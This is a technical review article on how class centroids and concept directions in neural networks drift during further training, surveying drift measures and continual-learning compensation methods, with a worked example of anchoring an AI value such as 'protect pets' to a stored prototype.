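# Stability of learned prototypes and concept centroids under continued training and fine-tuning

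## What a learned prototype is, and why a value might be tied to one

A learned prototype is a point inside a trained neural network that represents a category, such as "dog" or "pet". The network turns every input into a long list of numbers, which places it at a point in a space. Inputs of the same kind tend to land near each other, and the center of their cluster can serve as the category's prototype. Engineers use prototypes to classify images from a handful of examples, and they use the differences between prototypes to steer language models. The prototypes depend on the network's learned parameters, which developers usually keep changing by training the model on new data, new tasks or new rules of conduct. Each round of training can move the prototypes.

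That movement matters to anyone who saves a prototype and relies on it later. Most uses are modest, such as recognizing old classes after a model has learned new ones. A more ambitious use is to help define an AI system's values. If a system protects things of a certain kind and later divides that kind into finer ones, the old prototype might be used to decide which of the finer kinds the protection now covers.

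### Activations, checkpoints and further training

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of learned numbers, the weights, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. The vector a layer outputs for an input is that input's activation at that layer. In a large language model, this vector has thousands of entries, and one can treat it as a point in a space with that many dimensions.

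A text has one activation per token (a word or piece of a word), so researchers also have to choose which tokens' activations to use. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) uses the activation at the last token before the model's answer, while *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) averages activations over the tokens of the concept word. Two prototypes are comparable only if they come from the same layer and the same kind of position.

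Training changes a model's weights in many small steps, and a checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at one of those steps. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, for example, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) analyzed 57 checkpoints of the language model OLMo-7B, from step 1,000 to step 557,000.

The long first stretch of training, on broad data, goes by the name of pretraining. Fine-tuning continues from there on a smaller and more specific data set, for example dialogues that show how an assistant should behave. Full fine-tuning may change every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheaper method: as *LoRA* (2021) sets out, it freezes the original weight matrix $W_0$ and learns only a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices:

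$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, with the rank $r$ much smaller than $d$ or $k$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, this leaves 65,536 numbers to train instead of about 16.8 million. *BaLoRA* (2026), a later variant, describes the usual procedure. $B$ starts at zero, so every activation is unchanged at the first step, and after training the developers permanently add $BA$ to the weights. Prototypes can still move when the rank is low. The direct change to that layer's output lies in at most $r$ dimensions, but the formula does not limit its size, and later layers transform it further.

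Continual learning means training a model on tasks or classes one after another, usually without full access to the earlier data. For example, an image classifier might have to learn ten new species every month. Saved prototypes are attractive because one vector per class takes up far less storage than the old images.

### The centroid

The commonest choice of prototype is an average. *Episodic fine-tuning prototypical networks for optimization-based few-shot learning* (2024), a work on classifying sounds, gives the standard definition. Write $f_\theta(x)$ for the activation of input $x$ in a network with weights $\theta$, and $S_k$ for the available examples of class $k$. The centroid of the class is then

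$$c_k = \frac{1}{|S_k|} \sum_{x_i \in S_k} f_\theta(x_i)$$

The difficulty is that the centroid depends on the weights $\theta$, so the same examples give a different centroid when the weights change.

Nearest-centroid classification assigns a new input to the class whose centroid lies closest:

$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\min_k \, \lVert f_\theta(x) - c_k \rVert$$

The nearest-centroid rule is crude but works surprisingly well. *On Episodes, Prototypical Networks, and Few-shot Learning* (2020) compared it with two rules that look at individual labeled examples and found it the most effective of the three. Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky (2026), in *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities*, used a variant that scales each centroid to length one, takes its dot product with the activation and picks the class with the highest score. This variant always agrees with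 the nearest-centroid rule when all centroids have the same length, but the two can disagree otherwise. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the variant reached 85.5% accuracy with the vision model DINOv3 7B, with no training beyond the averaging used to compute the centroids.

In the same experiments, Avidan and colleagues measured the spread of each class around its center, relative to the center's distance from the origin, and got values from 0.4 to 4.3. In a class with a value above 1, examples typically lie farther from their center than the center lies from the origin. The amount of spread doesn't predict how well the prototype works. Among 89 classes with almost the same spread, accuracy ranged from 61.8% to 99.6%. Accuracy depended on the direction of the spread, because examples scattered toward the centers of rival classes. When the researchers randomly rotated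 each class's examples around its center, which changed neither the centers nor the amount of spread, accuracy rose to 100%. So the distance between two centers is not enough to determine how cleanly the network separates the classes.

A single point may also be too little to represent a class. "Pet" covers dogs, goldfish and tortoises, and their average could fall in a region where no actual pet lies. *Infinite Mixture Prototypes for Few-Shot Learning* (2019) therefore represents a class by a set of clusters and infers their number from the data. According to its analysis, using one mean per class with ordinary distance amounts to assuming that every class is a round cloud of the same width, but real classes may differ in shape and width.

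### Concept directions

Sometimes the interest lies in a property that cuts across classes, such as whether a request is harmful. Researchers then take the centroid $\mu_+$ of examples with the property and the centroid $\mu_-$ of examples without it, and subtract:

$$v = \mu_+ - \mu_-$$

The result is the difference-in-means concept direction, a vector that points from the second group toward the first. The direction depends on who sorts the examples. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* sorts arguments into valid and invalid by the model's own predictions, even when they are wrong, because it studies the model's notion of validity.

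The choice of comparison group matters too. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) distinguishes a contrast with the opposite (positive against negative sentiment) from a contrast with absence (positive sentiment against none). Comparing pets with wild animals would presumably bring out tameness and ownership, while comparing them with furniture would mostly bring out being an animal. Where no matched examples exist, a common stopgap is to subtract the average over the whole data set, as *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes.

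Subtraction has a further effect. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* splits each activation into a component that all words share and a component specific to the word, and removes the shared one. Suppose now that further training adds the same vector $s$ to every activation. Both centroids move by $s$, but

$$(\mu_+ + s) - (\mu_- + s) = \mu_+ - \mu_-$$

and the concept direction has not moved at all. Drift, meaning the change between two checkpoints measured on the same inputs at the same layer, can thus be large for a centroid and zero for a direction built from it.

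### Prototypes in psychology

The word "prototype" has an older use in the study of human categories. In her 1978 chapter *Principles of Categorization*, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch used it for the cases people judge to be the clearest members of a category. For instance, people consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin. They confirm that something belongs to a category faster when it is a typical member, and they agree closely on which members are typical even when they disagree about the category's boundary.

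Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, looked for the source of these judgments. They had 400 students list the attributes of 120 items from six categories, such as furniture and fruit, and scored each item by how widely the other members of its category shared its attributes. Within each category, the ranking by this score correlated with earlier typicality ratings at 0.84 to 0.94. The five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, while the five least typical had only two. For five of the categories, the researchers also used separate similarity ratings to place the items in a space. The items with the most widely shared attributes lay nearest the middle of that space, which is the finding that comes closest to a centroid.

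A prototype in Rosch's sense is different from a centroid. For natural categories, she called talk of a single prototype "a convenient grammatical fiction", a shorthand for many graded judgments of typicality. A centroid is a single vector, and it exists whether or not anyone finds any member of the category typical.

It is doubtful that a network's center for a concept matches the human prototype in practice. Shani and colleagues grouped the internal representations of more than 40 language models into clusters and compared these with human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the best layers averaged about 0.55. The models matched human typicality ratings much less well, with a correlation of 0.38 for BERT, an older model that reads text without generating it, and below 0.15 for most models that write text token by token. The test compared "robin" with the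 word "bird" and not with the average of all birds, so it does not rule out that robins lie near the center. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025), a study of Italian categories, is somewhat more favorable. Models picked the more typical of two members more accurately when the human data showed a wider gap between them. Together, I think these results are grounds for checking, case by case, whether a network's center for "pet" resembles what people have in mind.

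Typicality also doesn't measure worth. Rosch and Mervis told their raters that someone may prefer to own a Pekinese and still think a retriever is a more typical dog. Anyone who ties a value to a prototype therefore needs a separate argument that the value was meant for the typical cases.

### Goals that refer to old categories

The motive for tying a value to a prototype comes from a problem Peter de Blanc (2011) posed in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An agent predicts and evaluates the results of its actions with a model of the world, its ontology. Its goal is a utility function, which assigns a number to each state in that model. If the agent replaces the model with a better one, the goal may no longer be well-defined, because the states or objects it refers to may not occur in the new model. De Blanc's example is an agent with a goal about temperature, which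 it understands through the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are not fundamental and may not appear at all, it has no obvious way to evaluate anything. A human parallel, given on the online forum LessWrong, is a believer who loses faith in God and finds that goals built on that faith no longer make sense.

De Blanc's own remedy is to translate each new state into old ones with a map $\phi$, possibly with probabilities, and then apply the old utility function $U$. He tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right end of a corridor. The agent's model has four cells, but the corridor turns out to have five. He searched for the map under which the old and new models best predict each other. That map matched the new right end to the old one, so the agent kept its goal. It divided the middle cell of the new corridor almost evenly between two old cells,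 with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496.

That division did no harm because neither old cell had any value. If the goal had been to stand in the third of the four cells, the same map would have given full utility to the fourth new cell and about half to the middle one. De Blanc called the method ad hoc. It also needs an explicit list of states for both models, which a neural network does not provide. Distances between activations are a possible substitute.

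### Pets, robot pets and two kinds of anchor

Suppose developers train a household assistant to protect pets, and every pet in the training data is alive. Years later, robot dogs are common, and the developers train the assistant further on data full of them. Its single category of pets is now a parent category with two children, living pets and robot pets, and it is unclear which of the two "protect pets" refers to.

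The proposal is to attach the value to the child concept whose center is closest to the old prototype of "pet".

The rule is appealing because the people who set the goal don't have to foresee robots, and because it relies on clear cases, where human judgments are steadiest, rather than on the boundary. It also provides a rough measure of confidence, the margin, which is how much nearer the prototype lies to the closest child than to the next closest. Whether the rule picks the right child can be tested, and there are alternatives, such as protecting both kinds or asking the owners.

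"The old prototype" can mean either a stored anchor or a re-measured one. A stored anchor is the vector the developers computed in the old model and kept unchanged. They get a re-measured anchor by passing the original examples through the new model and averaging the resulting vectors.

A made-up case in two dimensions shows how much a stored anchor and a re-measured one can differ. In the old model, the pet examples average to the point (4, 0). Further training rotates the whole space by a quarter turn, so the same examples now average to (0, 4), and the distances between them stay the same. In the new model, living pets center on (0, 5) and robot pets on (3, 1). The stored anchor (4, 0) still uses the old model's coordinates, so it lies 1.4 units from the robots and 6.4 from the living animals, and the robots get the protection. The re-measured anchor (0, 4) lies 1 unit from the living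 animals and 4.2 from the robots, so the living animals get it instead.

Re-measuring the anchor requires the developers to have kept the examples, and the result depends heavily on which examples they chose. The new anchor also reflects the new model's mistakes. If further training has taught the assistant to represent dogs much as it represents vacuum cleaners, the center of the saved dog examples moves accordingly. A stored anchor avoids this problem, but it is usable only if drift between the two checkpoints is small compared with the margin.

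## How to measure whether a prototype has moved

Comparing drift with a margin requires measuring the drift, which researchers do in several ways. The measures can give completely different results for the same two checkpoints because they respond to different kinds of change. All of them start with activations recorded from the same inputs at the same layer of each checkpoint. In *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, for example, Si and Qin (2026) trained networks on one task after another and, after each task, passed the same held-out inputs from the first task through the network. Because the inputs and the layer were fixed, any difference in the activations came from training.

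### Distance and direction

Write $c_k$ for the center of concept $k$ in the old checkpoint and $c'_k$ for its center in the new one. The simplest measure is the Euclidean displacement, the straight-line distance between the two:

$$D_k = \lVert c'_k - c_k \rVert$$

A displacement of 5 units means little by itself, because activations are much larger in some models and layers than in others. Dividing by the distance to the nearest rival center gives it a scale:

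$$r_k = \frac{\lVert c'_k - c_k \rVert}{\min_{j \neq k} \lVert c_j - c_k \rVert}$$

A ratio of one half is a useful threshold. Let $g$ be the distance from $c_k$ to its nearest rival, and suppose every center has moved by less than $g/2$. The stored anchor $c_k$ is then less than $g/2$ from its own new center. Every rival started at least $g$ away and moved less than $g/2$, so it is still more than $g/2$ away, and the anchor is still closest to the right center. Above one half, this is no longer guaranteed, though the anchor may still work if its own center happens to remain the nearest.

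For a concept direction, the usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the old direction $v$ and the new one $v'$:

$$\cos(v, v') = \frac{v \cdot v'}{\lVert v \rVert \, \lVert v' \rVert}$$

A cosine of 1 means the direction is unchanged, 0 means the old and new directions are perpendicular, and −1 means the direction has reversed. The cosine doesn't depend on length, so if two centers drift straight toward each other until they nearly overlap, the direction between them still scores 1.

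Some researchers also drop the cosine's sign. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) takes the absolute value of every cosine, on the grounds that the sign depends only on which group is labelled "positive". A complete reversal then scores as no change, which is a serious problem for a direction that separates harmful from harmless. This could have mattered in Henry's own data, where about 72% of the example pairs for one concept, exfiltration (smuggling data out), had their labels reversed until Henry corrected them. Swapping that share of labels turns $v$ into roughly $-0.44v$, whose absolute cosine with the correct direction is still 1.

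### Shared movement, rearrangement and spread

The quarter turn from the pet example also shows how much the measures can differ. Suppose the old model places cat at (1, 0) and dog at (0, 1). After the turn, cat is at (0, 1) and dog is at (−1, 0).

Each center has moved 1.41 units, which is the distance between cat and dog, so the displacement ratio is 1. The direction from cat to dog has changed from (−1, 1) to (−1, −1), and the cosine between the old and new directions is 0. By these measures the drift is drastic. But cat and dog are still 1.41 units apart, and any method that uses only distances within the new model works as well as before. The stored dog anchor, however, is still at (0, 1), which is now cat's center.

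A rotation or shift shared by all concepts thus makes stored anchors unusable but preserves the relations between concepts. A rearrangement changes those relations. For example, the center for wolves might move closer to the center for dogs while all the others stay put, and no single transformation of the space undoes that. Finally, the examples of a concept can scatter more widely around a center that hasn't moved. Displacement and cosine then stay the same, even though individual dogs have become harder to tell from individual cats.

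To capture spread, one can compare the distance between two centers with the scatter around them. Henry uses this separation score:

$$S = \frac{\lVert \mu_+ - \mu_- \rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_+ + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma_-\right)}}$$

Here $\Sigma_+$ and $\Sigma_-$ are the covariance matrices of the two groups. The trace, $\operatorname{tr}$, adds up a group's variance over all dimensions, which equals the average squared distance of its examples from their center. In the example above, $S$ is 2.8 if cats and dogs typically lie 0.5 units from their centers. If that distance doubles, $S$ falls to 1.4 even though neither center has moved. $S$ is still incomplete because it includes only the amount of scatter, and Avidan and colleagues found that accuracy depends on the direction in which examples scatter.

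### Finding the best rotation

If a shared rotation is the problem, one can estimate it and undo it. The standard method is orthogonal Procrustes, which McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, applies to language models. Pass the same $n$ examples through both checkpoints, stack the activations as the rows of two matrices, and subtract from each matrix its own average row. Then find the matrix that turns the new activations into the old ones as closely as possible:

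$$R = \arg\min_{O^\top O = I} \lVert A_{\text{new}}\, O - A_{\text{old}} \rVert_F$$

The norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The condition $O^\top O = I$ allows rotations and reflections but no stretching. The solution is $R = UV^\top$, where $U \Sigma V^\top$ is the singular value decomposition of $A_{\text{new}}^\top A_{\text{old}}$. The mismatch left after the fit is the drift that no shift, rotation or reflection explains.

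For cat and dog the mismatch is zero. The fit also provides a way to carry a stored anchor into the new model's coordinates:

$$c_k^{\text{carried}} = (c_k - \bar a)\, R^\top + \bar a'$$

where $\bar a$ and $\bar a'$ are the average activations in the old and new checkpoints. This moves the old dog anchor from (0, 1) to (−1, 0), where dogs now are.

A carried anchor is a compromise between a stored and a re-measured one. Developers need to run some inputs through both models, but these don't have to be the original dog examples. If training has pushed the dog examples toward vacuum cleaners and only rotated the rest of the space, the carried anchor stays close to where dogs would have been without that shift. The method depends on one rotation describing the change well, which is only partly true in practice. Between an early and a late checkpoint of the small language model Pythia-70m, McCann's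 rotation corrected much of the mismatch but not all of it.

A good fit can also be misleading. A rotation in 512 dimensions has 130,816 free parameters, so it can overfit the examples used to find it and should be tested on examples left out of the fit. Fitting only a few class centers is riskier. In thousands of dimensions, a few unrelated vectors tend to be nearly perpendicular to one another, so if their lengths are similar, a rotation can match one such set to another almost perfectly, whatever concepts they represent.

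### Comparing relations without a rotation

Linear CKA (centered kernel alignment) avoids fitting anything. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the activations of the same examples in the old and new checkpoints, again with each matrix's average row subtracted. Then

$$\operatorname{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

An equivalent method is to make a table of the dot products between all pairs of examples for each checkpoint, then take the cosine between the two tables. The result ranges from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 under a shared shift, a shared rotation or a uniform rescaling, because these leave the pattern of similarities unchanged. It always equals 1 for two points, so it is informative only for larger sets.

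Si and Qin studied image classifiers that learned new tasks while rehearsing stored examples of old ones. They compared the activation vectors for individual images directly, and used CKA to compare the similarities between images. The vectors changed steadily as tasks accumulated, but the similarities were much more stable, and images of one class still formed visible clusters in new places.

The measured change also depends on which quantity is compared. In a second experiment, Si and Qin trained recurrent networks, which process an input over time, on 18 cognitive tasks. After 17 further tasks, the correlation with the original activity was about 0.63 for each unit's average activity and about 0.43 for its detailed time course. Averaging hid part of the change. A centroid is also an average, so it can stay stable while the activations it averages change.

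A more serious weakness of CKA for tying a value to a prototype is that it pools all relations into one number. For example, four concepts might lie on a line, with wolf at 0, dog at 1, robot dog at 3 and truck at 20. Training moves dog to 2 and leaves the others in place. Dog's nearest neighbor changes from wolf to robot dog, but CKA over the four points is 0.997 because the large, irrelevant distance to truck dominates the score.

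Related measures compare centroids directly. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) uses them to test how well a simplified model predicts a real model's centroids, but they work equally well for comparing two checkpoints. Representational similarity analysis computes the cosines between all pairs of centroids in each set and correlates the two lists. Another measure divides the centroids' average distance from their mean in one set by the same average in the other. This ratio detects uniform expansion or contraction, which CKA does not. Both measures average over many concepts, so anyone who relies on a dog anchor should also compare the dog centroid's distances to its neighbors before and after training.

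The following table lists which changes affect each measure.

| Measure | Shift of all concepts | Rotation of all concepts | Rearrangement | Wider spread around fixed centers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement of a center | Yes | Yes | Yes, for centers that move | No |
| Cosine of a concept direction | No | Yes | Usually | No |
| Separation score | No | No | Usually | Yes |
| Procrustes mismatch between centers | No | No | Yes | No |
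| Linear CKA over individual examples | No | No | Usually | Usually |

### The shared mean

People also take cosines between the centers themselves, and these can look reassuring for a bad reason. A model's activations often have a large average, a vector $m$ common to all inputs. The old center of a concept is then $m + d$ and the new one $m + d'$, where $d$ and $d'$ are the parts specific to the concept. Suppose $m$ has length 3, $d$ and $d'$ have length 1, and all three are perpendicular. The cosine between the two centers is

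$$\frac{(m+d)\cdot(m+d')}{\lVert m+d \rVert \, \lVert m+d' \rVert} = \frac{9}{10} = 0.9$$

The part specific to the concept has turned by 90 degrees, and the score still suggests that almost nothing happened.

In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) compare activations whose mean is far from zero to the stars in a distant galaxy, which all lie in nearly the same direction from Earth however far apart they are. When they clustered activations, the average cosine between different cluster centers was 0.362 in the language model Pythia-160m and 0.298 in the vision model DinoV2. After they subtracted the mean activation, the averages fell to 0.002 and −0.001. They compared different centers within one model, but a nonzero mean also inflates the cosine between an old center and a new one.

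The correction is to subtract each checkpoint's own mean, computed over the same broad set of inputs:

$$\tilde c_k = c_k - \bar a, \qquad \tilde c'_k = c'_k - \bar a'$$

In the example above, centering lowers the cosine from 0.9 to 0. How much it changes the result in a real model depends on the intervention. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) kept a model's weights fixed, changed only the material in its prompt, and compared the activations for 1,000 examples before and after the change. Centering lowered the similarity in each case. The centered cosine was 0.845 when the added material was padding, but 0.155 for prefix tuning, which puts trained vectors in front of the input.

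The two means have to come from the same inputs. If developers computed the new mean on data full of robot dogs and the old one on data without any, the difference between the data sets would look like drift. Brzozowski and Chung also advise against dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, a common preprocessing step, because the result then depends on the choice of coordinate axes, which is arbitrary in a language model's residual stream.

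Centering removes the shared shift from the score but not from the model, so an anchor stored in raw coordinates is still off by the full length of $\bar a' - \bar a$. That length is worth reporting separately. Concept directions don't need centering, because a shared shift cancels in them.

### Noise from the choice of examples

A center computed from a few dozen examples is only an estimate. If examples typically lie a distance $s$ from the true center, the average of $n$ randomly chosen ones typically misses it by $s/\sqrt{n}$, or about $0.18s$ for 32 examples. In the most scattered class that Avidan and colleagues measured, $s$ was 4.3 times the center's distance from the origin, so the average of 32 examples would miss the center by about three quarters of the center's distance from the origin. Computing the center from the same examples in both checkpoints cancels much of this error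 in the measured drift, and all of it if training shifted every activation by the same amount.

Researchers often use the bootstrap to estimate how noisy a direction is. They resample the existing examples, allowing repeats, then recompute the direction and measure how far it turns. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, did this 200 times for six directions in the language model OLMo-2 1B. Each direction represented one category of Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of moral judgment with categories such as care and loyalty. Each was computed from 32 sentence pairs, with one moral and one neutral sentence per pair. The average cosine between a resampled direction and the original was 0.74 to 0.80 in layers 0 to 5, and above 0.80 in layers 6 to 15.

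Those figures suggest that sampling error alone could look like drift. If 0.80 is also the typical cosine between a measured direction and the ideal one, two directions measured from separate samples would have a cosine of only about 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64. Someone who used fresh examples for the second checkpoint could therefore report a cosine of 0.64 even if the model had not changed.

Reblitz-Richardson's directions are the weights of trained probes, and the training adds noise. In an early version of the study, the average cosine among the six directions jumped between about 0.38 and 0.28 during pretraining, with spikes at multiples of 5,000 steps. The jumps came from randomness in the probe training and vanished when every probe used the same seed. A difference in means involves no training, so it avoids this noise. The choice of method matters, because the two methods' directions for the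 same foundation had a cosine of only 0.67 to 0.72.

Refusal directions are much steadier. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, subtracted the centroid of harmless prompts a model answered from the centroid of harmful prompts it refused. They built a reference direction from almost 20,000 prompts and compared it with directions from 100 random draws of 32 prompts of each kind. The mean cosine was 0.96 (0.92 in the paper's summary table), and the lowest was 0.90. The moral study used the same number of examples per group, so sample size cannot explain the gap. The models, methods and concepts all differ, and refusal may be a stronger contrast than care or fairness.

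Resampling from a single pool of examples misses a larger source of error, the choice of the pool itself. When Joad and colleagues built the refusal direction from XSTest, a separate benchmark for excessive refusals, its mean cosine with directions from the original pool was only 0.70. Reblitz-Richardson repeated the moral measurements in a larger OLMo model, using five short scenarios per foundation that psychologists had validated independently. The cosines with the original directions ranged from 0.07 to 0.21, which is more than chance would produce in 4,096 dimensions but far less than one would expect from two measurements of the same thing. Part of the disagreement must come from using so few scenarios, but the choice of saved examples could still easily affect a "pet" anchor more than a bootstrap would show.

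### Matching layers

The concept's direction also has to be taken from the same layer in both checkpoints, because it changes greatly across the layers of a single model. Henry measured this change in 29 language models for 17 concepts, including sentiment, negation and deception, with about 250 sentence pairs per concept. Henry divided each model's layers into zones around the peaks of the separation score $S$ and compared the concept's direction at the start of each zone with its direction at the end. The cosine between the two directions averaged 0.285 and was below 0.1 in 15% of cases, and no model averaged above 0.5.

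Noise explains little of this. Henry split the pairs in half and computed a direction from each half at the same layer. The two directions agreed at about 0.97 in seven models and at 0.76 in an eighth, gemma-2-2b. That check used the layers where the concept stands out most. Directions at the start of a zone are probably noisier, so the fair benchmark is somewhat lower than 0.97, but hardly as low as 0.285.

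The average of 0.285 depends on how finely the method divides the layers, since a direction can rotate less within a narrow zone. The largest change in a single step is barely affected by this, and the directions on either side of that step had an average cosine of about 0.62. A researcher who compared layer 12 of the old checkpoint with layer 13 of the new one could therefore find what looks like substantial drift even if the two models were identical.

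Further training may change the layer at which a concept settles. A comparison at one fixed layer would then show a low cosine even if the old direction reappears intact one layer later. Comparing the old direction with the new ones at several neighboring layers would reveal this shift, but a stored anchor would still fail if the system kept using it at the original layer.

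## Class centers in image classifiers that keep learning new classes

In class-incremental learning, a form of continual learning, an image classifier learns a few new classes with each task and must then recognize all the classes it has seen so far. In the strictest version, called exemplar-free, the developers keep no old images, either to save memory or because privacy rules forbid it. For each old class, they keep its center, sometimes with a measure of the spread around it.

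A standard test uses CIFAR-100, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in 100 classes, with 500 training images per class. Researchers commonly split it into ten tasks of ten classes. After the tenth task, 90 of the 100 class centers come from earlier versions of the network, which has gone through nine more rounds of training since the oldest were computed. The network is not allowed to train on the old images, but researchers still have them and can compute where the centers of the old classes now lie.

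### Why old centers go stale

All classes share one set of weights. Suppose a network has learned "pickup truck" and the next task contains "bus" and "streetcar". Adjusting the weights to separate buses from streetcars also changes the activations for pickup trucks, which have wheels and windows too. The new training data contains no pickup trucks, so nothing in it counteracts this change.

A nearest-centroid classifier then compares activations from the new network with centers computed by several old ones. The centers for buses and streetcars were computed most recently, so images of those classes land close to them. If pickup trucks now lie 3 units from their stored center and 2 units from the center for buses, the classifier labels them buses, even if trucks and buses still form separate clusters. In general, this biases the classifier toward the most recently learned classes, as Xu and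 Krawczyk (2026) explain in *Two-Way Is Better Than One*.

Developers usually slow the drift with distillation, which penalizes differences between the old and new networks' outputs for the current images, but much of the drift remains. Gomez-Villa, Goswami and colleagues (2024), in *Exemplar-free Continual Representation Learning via Learnable Drift Compensation*, tested how much of the resulting drop in accuracy comes from outdated centers. They trained a network on the ten CIFAR-100 tasks and tracked its accuracy on the classes from the first two or three. With centers stored when those classes were learned and never updated, accuracy fell far below that of a network trained on all the classes together. Recomputing the centers by passing the old images through the new network recovered a major part of the lost accuracy.

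So the network could still tell most of the old classes apart, but the stored centers were in the wrong places. This suggests that anchors re-measured after further training are more reliable than stored ones. It also raised the hope that developers could correct the old centers without the old images.

### Semantic Drift Compensation

*Semantic Drift Compensation for Class-Incremental Learning* (Yu, Twardowski and colleagues, 2020) introduced an early repair method, SDC. The method infers how the features of old images move, which developers can't observe, from the observed movement of current images' features.

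Before training on a new task, pass each of its images $x_i$ through the network and record the activation. Do the same after training, and subtract:

$$\delta_i = f_{\text{new}}(x_i) - f_{\text{old}}(x_i)$$

Some of these images lay close to the old center $c_k$ before training, and their movement is the best clue to how the center moved. Each image therefore gets a weight that falls with its distance from $c_k$ in the old network:

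$$w_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert f_{\text{old}}(x_i) - c_k \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The estimated drift is the weighted mean of the movements, and the method adds it to the center:

$$\hat\Delta_k = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, \delta_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad c_k \leftarrow c_k + \hat\Delta_k$$

Yu and colleagues scaled activations to length one and mostly set $\sigma$ to 0.3. An image then has a weight of about 0.8 at 0.2 units from the center, 0.2 at 0.54 units, and 0.01 at 0.9 units.

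Suppose the task has just two images, with weights 0.8 and 0.2. The nearer one moves by (0.2, 0) and the farther one by (0, 0.4). The weights add up to 1, so the estimated drift is

$$0.8 \times (0.2,\ 0) + 0.2 \times (0,\ 0.4) = (0.16,\ 0.08)$$

The method moves a center stored at (0.5, 0.5) to (0.66, 0.58). After the next task, it repeats the procedure from this corrected position, so any error in that position carries over.

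On photographs of 200 bird species, split into six tasks, plain fine-tuning with uncorrected centers ended at an average accuracy of 37.4%. SDC raised this to 49.3%. When Yu and colleagues also penalized changes to weights that had been important for earlier tasks, SDC helped less, raising accuracy from 54.2% to 56.4%, presumably because the centers had moved less. They also found that SDC brought the stored centers closer to the true ones but removed only part of the drift.

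The bird experiments started from a network pretrained on ImageNet. SDC has trouble with networks that start from random weights, which change much more. If no current image lies near an old center, SDC gives every image a tiny weight, but it divides by the sum of these weights, so distant images determine the estimate. Goswami, Soutif–Cormerais and colleagues (2024), in *Resurrecting Old Classes with New Data for Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, compared the estimated drift with the true drift on CIFAR-100 split into five tasks. The cosine between the two was typically about 0.15, and for some classes it was negative, so the correction moved those centers away from their true positions. With ten tasks, SDC reached a final accuracy of 41.4%, compared with 41.3% for uncorrected centers.

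### Altering new images to stand in for old ones

Goswami and colleagues proposed Adversarial Drift Compensation (ADC), which creates images near an old class center when no current image lies there. The method borrows from adversarial examples, which are images altered to make a network misclassify them.

For each old class, ADC picks the 100 current images whose activations in the old network lie closest to the class's center. It then changes their pixels in small steps that bring the activations closer still:

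$$x \leftarrow x - \alpha\, \frac{\nabla_x L}{\lVert \nabla_x L \rVert}, \qquad L = \lVert f_{\text{old}}(x) - c_k \rVert^2$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the change in the pixels that increases the distance fastest, so ADC steps the opposite way, and three steps are enough. It keeps the images that the old network now assigns to the old class, on average 59 of the 100 in the ten-task CIFAR-100 test. For example, the old network can classify an altered picture of a bus as a pickup truck, though a person would see no truck in it. ADC then passes the kept images through both networks and adds their average movement to the center.

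The method works only if the altered images stay close to the old class in the new network. Goswami and colleagues checked this with the old data and found that images closer to the old center in the old network also tended to be closer to the true center in the new one. They credit distillation, which keeps the two networks similar. The relationship might not hold after a more drastic update to the network.

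ADC's estimates were much better than SDC's. Their cosine with the true drift was typically about 0.9 at first and fell to an average of 0.7 in later tasks. With ten tasks, final accuracy rose from 41.3% to 46.5%, and the average gain over five different class orders was about as large. ADC also did better than re-measuring the centers from 20 saved images per class. An average of 20 images typically misses the true center by about 0.22 times the scatter of the class, apparently a larger error than ADC's. It is therefore better to save more than a handful of examples for re-measuring an anchor.

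A cosine of 0.7 is less accurate than it may sound. It corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. Even if the correction has the best possible length, the center is still off by

$$\sqrt{1 - 0.7^2} \approx 0.71$$

times the original drift. At a cosine of 0.9 the remaining error is 0.44 times the drift, and at 0.15 it is 0.99, so SDC corrected almost nothing in that test. Accuracy can still improve noticeably with an error of 0.71, because some of the remaining error may point in directions where there are no rival classes. For an anchor that has to decide between two close subclasses, I would count on no such luck.

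### Learning a map from the old space to the new

SDC and ADC both estimate how a center has moved and shift it accordingly. Gomez-Villa and colleagues use two-dimensional clouds of points to illustrate the limits of this approach. SDC finds the new center exactly when the whole space only shifts, but not when the space also rotates and stretches.

Their own method, Learnable Drift Compensation (LDC), learns a map $p$ from old activations to new ones. It fits the map on the $N$ images of the current task:

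$$\min_p \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert p(f_{\text{old}}(x_i)) - f_{\text{new}}(x_i) \rVert^2$$

and then replaces each stored center $c_k$ with $p(c_k)$. This requires the old network but neither old images nor labels. On the first three CIFAR-100 tasks, it improved accuracy by around 38% in a network that had learned its features without labels.

LDC produces a carried anchor, like the Procrustes rotation, but its linear map can also stretch some directions and flatten others. This lets it follow more kinds of drift, at the risk of distorting distances that matter. Both fits are most reliable near the current images, and an old center may be far from all of them.

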